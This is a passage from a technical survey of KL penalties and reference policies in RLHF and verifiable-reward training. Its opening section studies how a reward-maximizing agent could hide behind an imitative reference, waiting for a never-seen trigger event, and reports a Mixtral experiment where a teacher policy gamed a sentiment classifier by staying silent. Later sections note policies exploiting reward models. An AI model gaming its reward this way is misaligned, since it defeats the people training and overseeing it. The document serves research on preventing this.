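Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of human behavior. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. Any program that predicts people well has a variant with an added instruction to start maximizing the reward after some event that has never happened. Both versions have made identical predictions so far, so the data don't change their relative weights. If the instruction adds 20 bits, the variant has at least 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, of the original's weight. An agent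 can wait for the event and then maximize reward for the rest of its existence, with a total divergence from the predictor of at most about 20 log 2 ≈ 13.9 nats.

More human data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that has yet to happen more complex, which raises the theorem's limit on the divergence, but extremely slowly. The argument also assumes that a short program can find a policy with near-maximal reward, and that such a policy would be harmful.

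Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model, which played both a teacher and a student in conversations of up to 256 tokens. They trained the teacher to elicit replies from the student that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. They couldn't find a fixed penalty that worked, so they built a hard limit on total KL divergence into the policy.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored its silence as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

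Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence less frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking total divergence. They also doubt that one in 22,000 human conversations, the rarity that corresponds to 10 nats, would contain such a silent teacher, but they did not check this against Mixtral's training data. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a simple pattern in an imitative model while diverging little from it, but it doesn't test the claim that near-maximal rewards have simple programs.

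Their proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the people assigns to it. If one of those models is accurate, no action is more likely under the reference than among people, so an action that people never take has probability zero. The probabilities may add up to less than one, in which case the system sometimes asks a person for help instead of acting. Nobody yet has a practical way to build this reference for a large language model.

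### Chi-squared penalties

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1,

grows in proportion to the probability ratio itself. The table shows the smallest values of both divergences when a policy raises the frequency of a one-in-a-million behavior.

| New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
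|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| Nearly 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting when a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method, χPO, adds chi-squared regularization through a one-line change to DPO. They prove that χPO needs only enough data to cover one good policy, rather than every candidate policy.

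A chi-squared penalty also blocks the power-law construction above, because the gain in average reward can't exceed the reward's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. When the policy puts 1% of its responses above a threshold of 1,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, although the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. This protection disappears if the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite. The penalty also applies equally to rare exploits and rare correct answers, so it may suppress the discoveries that people use reinforcement learning to find.

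### Better rewards and fresh labels

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a policy kept near the reference still maximizes the wrong reward, and recommends correcting the reward directly. The 2022 measurements partly support this, since larger reward models had a smaller b, the constant responsible for the decline.

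Another remedy is to collect new labels for the current policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate its effect. If k rounds of labeling and retraining each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final true reward increases by b d log k. With b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, where the earlier example peaked, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to about 4.3. This extrapolation assumes that every new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the reference, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

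Fresh labels might also overcome the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because people could compare the unusual responses the policy has begun to produce. Aouad and colleagues assume that the compared pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

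## 2025–2026: Training on checkable answers with a weak, moving or absent reference

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the output, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or by running generated code against unit tests. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. From 2025, developers used verifiable rewards to train language models that reason for thousands of tokens before they answer. Many developers dropped the KL penalty, weakened it or changed its reference.

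### Why the case for the penalty weakened

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that RLHF needed the KL penalty to keep the policy where its reward model was accurate. A rule-based checker applies the same test to any response. They therefore set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0, which also saves the memory and computation a reference model uses. They cite another group's work for the possibility that this improves results.

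A verifiable reward avoids the errors that grow with distance from a reward model's training data, but the check itself can still be wrong. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) explains that a checker usually scores only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that ends in the right number earns full reward. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes removing problems where most of a model's attempts agreed with one another but not with the official solution, because the official solution was then more likely to be wrong.

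Long reasoning also makes the same β more restrictive. If a 10,000-token response diverges from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence is 100 nats. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would then lower the objective by 2, twice the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. A β of 0.001 would lower it by 0.1.

Some developers dropped the reference because of the memory and computation it required. A frozen copy of a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and it has to process every response to supply the reference probabilities. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the reference because it and the policy did not fit together in the memory of the two H100 processors available.

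### DeepSeek-R1's small penalty and moving reference

Most of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The standard version also has PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

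*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to its base model, without supervised examples of reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference with the latest policy. They explained that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stable training.

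DeepSeek's researchers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. The final DeepSeek-R1 still needed reward models for general helpfulness and safety. The researchers used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them.

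R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed languages. Its reward didn't cover either fault, and a weak penalty toward a moving reference did little to prevent them. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward made the model slightly less accurate. Mistral saw English, Chinese and Russian mixed together in its preliminary experiments and added a similar reward worth 0.1 points. Both companies had to specify by hand something that a strong frozen reference might have preserved, which was the original argument for *Sequence Tutor*.

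### Recipes without a penalty

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the KL term from GRPO. They wrote that a reasoning model's distribution can diverge significantly from the initial model during training, and "thus this restriction is not necessary". Mistral gave a similar reason in *Magistral*, adding that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty and that keeping a reference copy wasn't worth the compute. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, also omits the penalty, following DAPO.

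A policy that diverges from its reference may not need to. Some of the drift may have nothing to do with correct answers, and a KL penalty could remove that part. The DAPO experiments don't settle whether the divergence is necessary, because removing the penalty was not one of the steps they measured. They added five other techniques to plain GRPO one at a time, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%.

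Other recent work keeps a reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a frozen copy of the base model and the same penalty coefficient as DeepSeek, 0.001. *Off-Context GRPO* also uses the base model as its reference. Nvidia's ProRL (2025) keeps a penalty but periodically resets the reference to a recent version of the policy, and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 (2025) uses the current policy as the reference for each new update.

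By 2026, several developers of open-weight models had gone further and were training without a KL penalty. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models reports that GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. This evidence comes almost entirely from developers who publish their methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, doesn't reveal whether the company used a penalty, a moving reference or neither, and the DAPO researchers complained that it concealed the key technical details.

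### The 2010 update applied to responses

Using the latest policy as the reference brings back the method that Peters and colleagues developed for robots. Their update in REPS was

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp( δ(s, a)/η ).

For a language model with a moving reference and a whole response y to a prompt x as one action, the exact solution of each penalized problem is

π_{k+1}(y|x) ∝ π_k(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

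When the task has only one step, the Bellman error δ is the reward minus a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect the policy, so the two updates have the same form. The remaining difference is that REPS calculates its temperature η from a limit on KL divergence, while the second formula takes β as given. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) treats both as mirror descent, a general method that penalizes each step's distance from the last solution. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) uses the same update for continuous control, with action values in place of the reward.

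DeepSeek's procedure resembles REPS more in its choice of reference than in how tightly it restrains the policy. At β = 0.001, the exact solution for a single fixed reference would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1,000), so the model would almost always correctly answer any problem it had a realistic chance of solving. In practice, the model took thousands of training steps to improve, so the size and number of the gradient steps limited the policy's movement far more than the penalty did.

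A frozen reference and a moving one can also appear in the same update. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), the policy for a one-turn task with a fixed reward would change according to

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π₀(y)^{hβ} π_k(y)^{1−hβ} exp( h r(y) ),

where h is the size of the step. Suppose two answers start with equal probability and have rewards of 1 and 0. With h = 1 and β = 0.25, the better answer's probability rises to 0.73, 0.85 and 0.91 over three updates, then levels off at 0.98, the value that exponential tilting of π₀ gives. If the frozen reference is left out, the probability keeps rising toward 1.

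The choice of reference also changes which behavior the penalty preserves. *SPOGW* (2025), a method for improving automated workflows, allows either the initial model or the previous round's checkpoint as its reference. When the checkpoint generated the training data, *SPOGW* applies the penalty only to responses with above-average rewards, because applying it to the others would hold the policy to the checkpoint's poor strategies.

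### Restraints that remain without a penalty

Setting β to 0 removes only the explicit penalty for moving away from a reference. PPO-style clipping still sets a limit above which raising a token's probability no longer improves the objective while the policy trains on one batch. The table shows this limit for a token that starts with a probability of 1%. The DeepSeek figures are for the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1.

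| Recipe | Reference for the KL penalty | β | Highest useful probability after one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Frozen supervised model | 0.02 | 1.2% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Latest policy, copied every 400 steps | 0.001 | 11% |
| *DAPO* | None | 0 | 1.28% |
| *Magistral* | None | 0 | 1.26–1.28% |

DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty but hardly restricted the probability ratio, while DAPO and Magistral removed the penalty and clipped the ratio tightly. A method without a KL term can therefore restrain individual updates more than one with it. DeepSeek warned that a lower clipping limit discards the learning signal from many tokens, and that a higher one may make training unstable.

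Small learning rates also restrain the policy. So does the starting model, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy sometimes produces. Lambert presents as healthy a public training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that used β = 0. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

These other restraints aren't always enough. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes controlled experiments with models trained from scratch, so there is no pretrained model to serve as a reference. The researchers gave GRPO a penalty of β = 0.04 toward the policy that had generated the current batch. Without it, errors increased during training on tasks with a reward only at the end. They explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to its data while it trains on the same batch several times. That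 is the purpose of a trust region, so the result is little evidence about the value of staying near a pretrained model.

### Relaxing the penalty where the model is unsure

A uniform penalty weights every departure from the reference equally, but a model that has to learn something new may need to change only a few decisions. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this by training an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise.

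The model tended to fail where it had to process the extra digits, because it treated the number as if it were shorter. A mistake there always led to a wrong sum. The model was also less certain about these "critical tokens" than about the rest of its output. On a scale from 0 (a completely even choice) to 1 (complete certainty), the gap in certainty was 0.33 for a model trained on three digits and 0.13 for one trained on seven.

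The researchers therefore multiplied the penalty for each token by C^m, where C is the pretrained model's certainty on this scale and m is a setting. With 20 possible characters, C is about 0.77 if the model splits its probability evenly between two of them, and about 0.98 if it splits it 99% to 1%. At m = 10, the penalty falls to about 7% of its original size in the first case and about 83% in the second.

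They compared this with the ordinary penalty on a model that had been trained on seven digits and had to learn eight. The weighted penalty gave significantly higher accuracy across a wide range of values for m. It also kept the probability of the right choice at critical tokens high, whereas with the ordinary penalty that probability rose but repeatedly fell back toward its initial level.

Despite the paper's title, the method ignores the penalty only where the pretrained model is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't help when that model is confidently wrong. They also found that models pretrained on longer numbers started out more accurate but tended to stop improving during reinforcement learning. Those models' remaining errors were mostly copying mistakes, which are less systematic than errors at critical tokens. The study used a small model, one task and a fixed format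 for the working, so it can't show how much the weighting would help a large reasoning model.

### Forgetting and the nearest successful policy

*APO* (2025) tests whether removing the KL penalty damages other abilities in models that reason about images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and reasoned better at most training steps, but its reasoning later declined gradually. With the penalty, it did worse on reasoning but consistently better on general benchmarks. The researchers concluded that the model forgot because it moved further from the reference. They keep the penalty but weaken it for correct responses to difficult problems.

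Mistral's *Magistral*, by contrast, reports that reinforcement learning on text alone, with no penalty, maintained or improved the model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions. Both results can be true because *Magistral* compares a model before and after training, whereas APO compares training with and without a penalty. A penalty might have preserved more of Magistral's abilities, or the larger model and different data might have made one unnecessary.

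Reinforcement learning may also stay fairly close to the starting model because it learns from the policy's own responses. Among policies that always solve a problem, the one closest to the starting model drops that model's wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of its correct ones, as in Khalifa and colleagues' solution for required features.

If the starting model solves a problem by algebra 8% of the time and by geometry 2% of the time, the closest policy that always solves it uses algebra in 80% of its responses and geometry in 20%. Its divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. A supervised model trained to copy a teacher's correct solution would have to move 13.8 nats if that solution had a starting probability of one in a million. This bears on the argument for dropping the penalty, because a policy doesn't have to move very far from the starting model to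 become reliable on problems it sometimes solves.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the exact update with a moving reference converges to this closest policy. At β = 1, the chance of a correct answer in the example rises from 10% to 23% after one update, 69% after three and 94% after five. Algebra stays four times as common as geometry throughout, so dropping the original reference doesn't by itself remove its influence.

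*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports evidence for this tendency. As Lambert summarizes it, reinforcement learning is biased toward solutions with low KL divergence from the original model, so it retains more of that model's earlier abilities than supervised training does at the same performance on the new task. This divergence, measured on the new task's data, predicted how much a model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. Learning from the policy's own samples fully accounted for the advantage. Reinforcement learning also trains on wrong answers as well as right ones, but this made no discernible difference.

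The divergence in that study has the original model as its first argument, so it rises when the trained model stops giving responses that the original often gave. But its correlation with forgetting doesn't establish that adding a penalty would prevent forgetting. InstructGPT also learned from its own responses, with a penalty, and still lost accuracy on reading comprehension and translation.

Lambert also cites a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues that measured how well training transfers. Models learned to navigate using absolute directions such as north and east, then had to follow relative ones such as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the altered task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3%. The result supports training models on their own samples, although the experiment tested a variation on the trained task, not unrelated abilities.

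### Does the penalized optimum lose diversity?

Korbak and colleagues had defended the KL penalty as a way to keep a model's output varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that in common settings, including a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, the optimal distribution instead tends to concentrate on a single region of high reward. Because the objective itself causes this loss of diversity, better training wouldn't prevent it.

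Exponential tilting supports part of this claim. If the reference prefers one correct method to another by 99 to 1 and their rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps that preference. A low β also magnifies small differences in reward. At β = 0.001, a 0.01-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by exp(10), or about 22,000. Magistral's length penalty alone can subtract up to 0.1 points.

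With exactly equal rewards, however, the optimum never makes a correct answer less probable than before. In the algebra example, the share of responses that use geometry rises from 2% to 20%. So if training with equal rewards makes rare correct methods disappear, the cause must be how the policy learns rather than the penalized optimum.

Ordinary gradient training can have this effect. Suppose a policy stores one score for each response and makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient for a response's score is its probability times its advantage. With an average reward of 0.1, the gradient is 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 for algebra and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for geometry. Each step therefore raises the score of the more common method by more, although both methods are correct. The exact exponential update raises both scores equally. Sampling makes the problem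 worse, because a group of 16 responses has about a 72% chance of containing no geometry.

The DAPO paper reports such narrowing in its first experiments, where some groups of responses became nearly identical. It attributes this to the upper clipping limit, which lets a token with a 90% probability rise almost to certainty, while a token with a 1% probability cannot rise above 1.2%. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability kept the output more varied. The paper leaves the lower limit unchanged because loosening it could reduce some tokens' probabilities to zero.

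*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead changes the penalty, using divergences that are also measured on text the base model would have written. Suppose the base model uses two methods with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training reduces the second to 0.001. The usual divergence, KL(π‖π₀), is then 0.22 nats, while KL(π₀‖π) is 0.88. As the probability of the rare method approaches zero, KL(π‖π₀) stays near 0.22 but KL(π₀‖π) grows without limit. A penalty that includes KL(π₀‖π) therefore protects rare methods more strongly, but it also protects the base model's habitual mistakes.

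### Staying close to the model that generated the data

When a model is trained to use tools, one task can involve dozens of exchanges with a computer, and the policy may change several times before the task ends. The software that generates text can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same text than the software that trains the model. Lambert argues that in this setting, drift from the model that generated the samples causes more failures than drift from the initial model.

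He bases this partly on TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, which he helped develop. Training became less stable when tasks went beyond 10 turns, but this did not happen with tasks under 5 turns. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to 0.

Newer methods measure the mismatch with the sampling model more directly than PPO's clipping, which uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. That ratio can be misleading for rare tokens. If a token goes from 0.01% to 0.1%, the ratio is 10, far outside the usual range, although the probability has moved by only 0.09 percentage points. Clipping does nothing when a token drops from 90% to 75%, a move of 15 points, because the ratio is 0.83. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, a 2026 method that Lambert describes, estimates how much probability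 has moved and excludes tokens where the amount is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi also exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training models.
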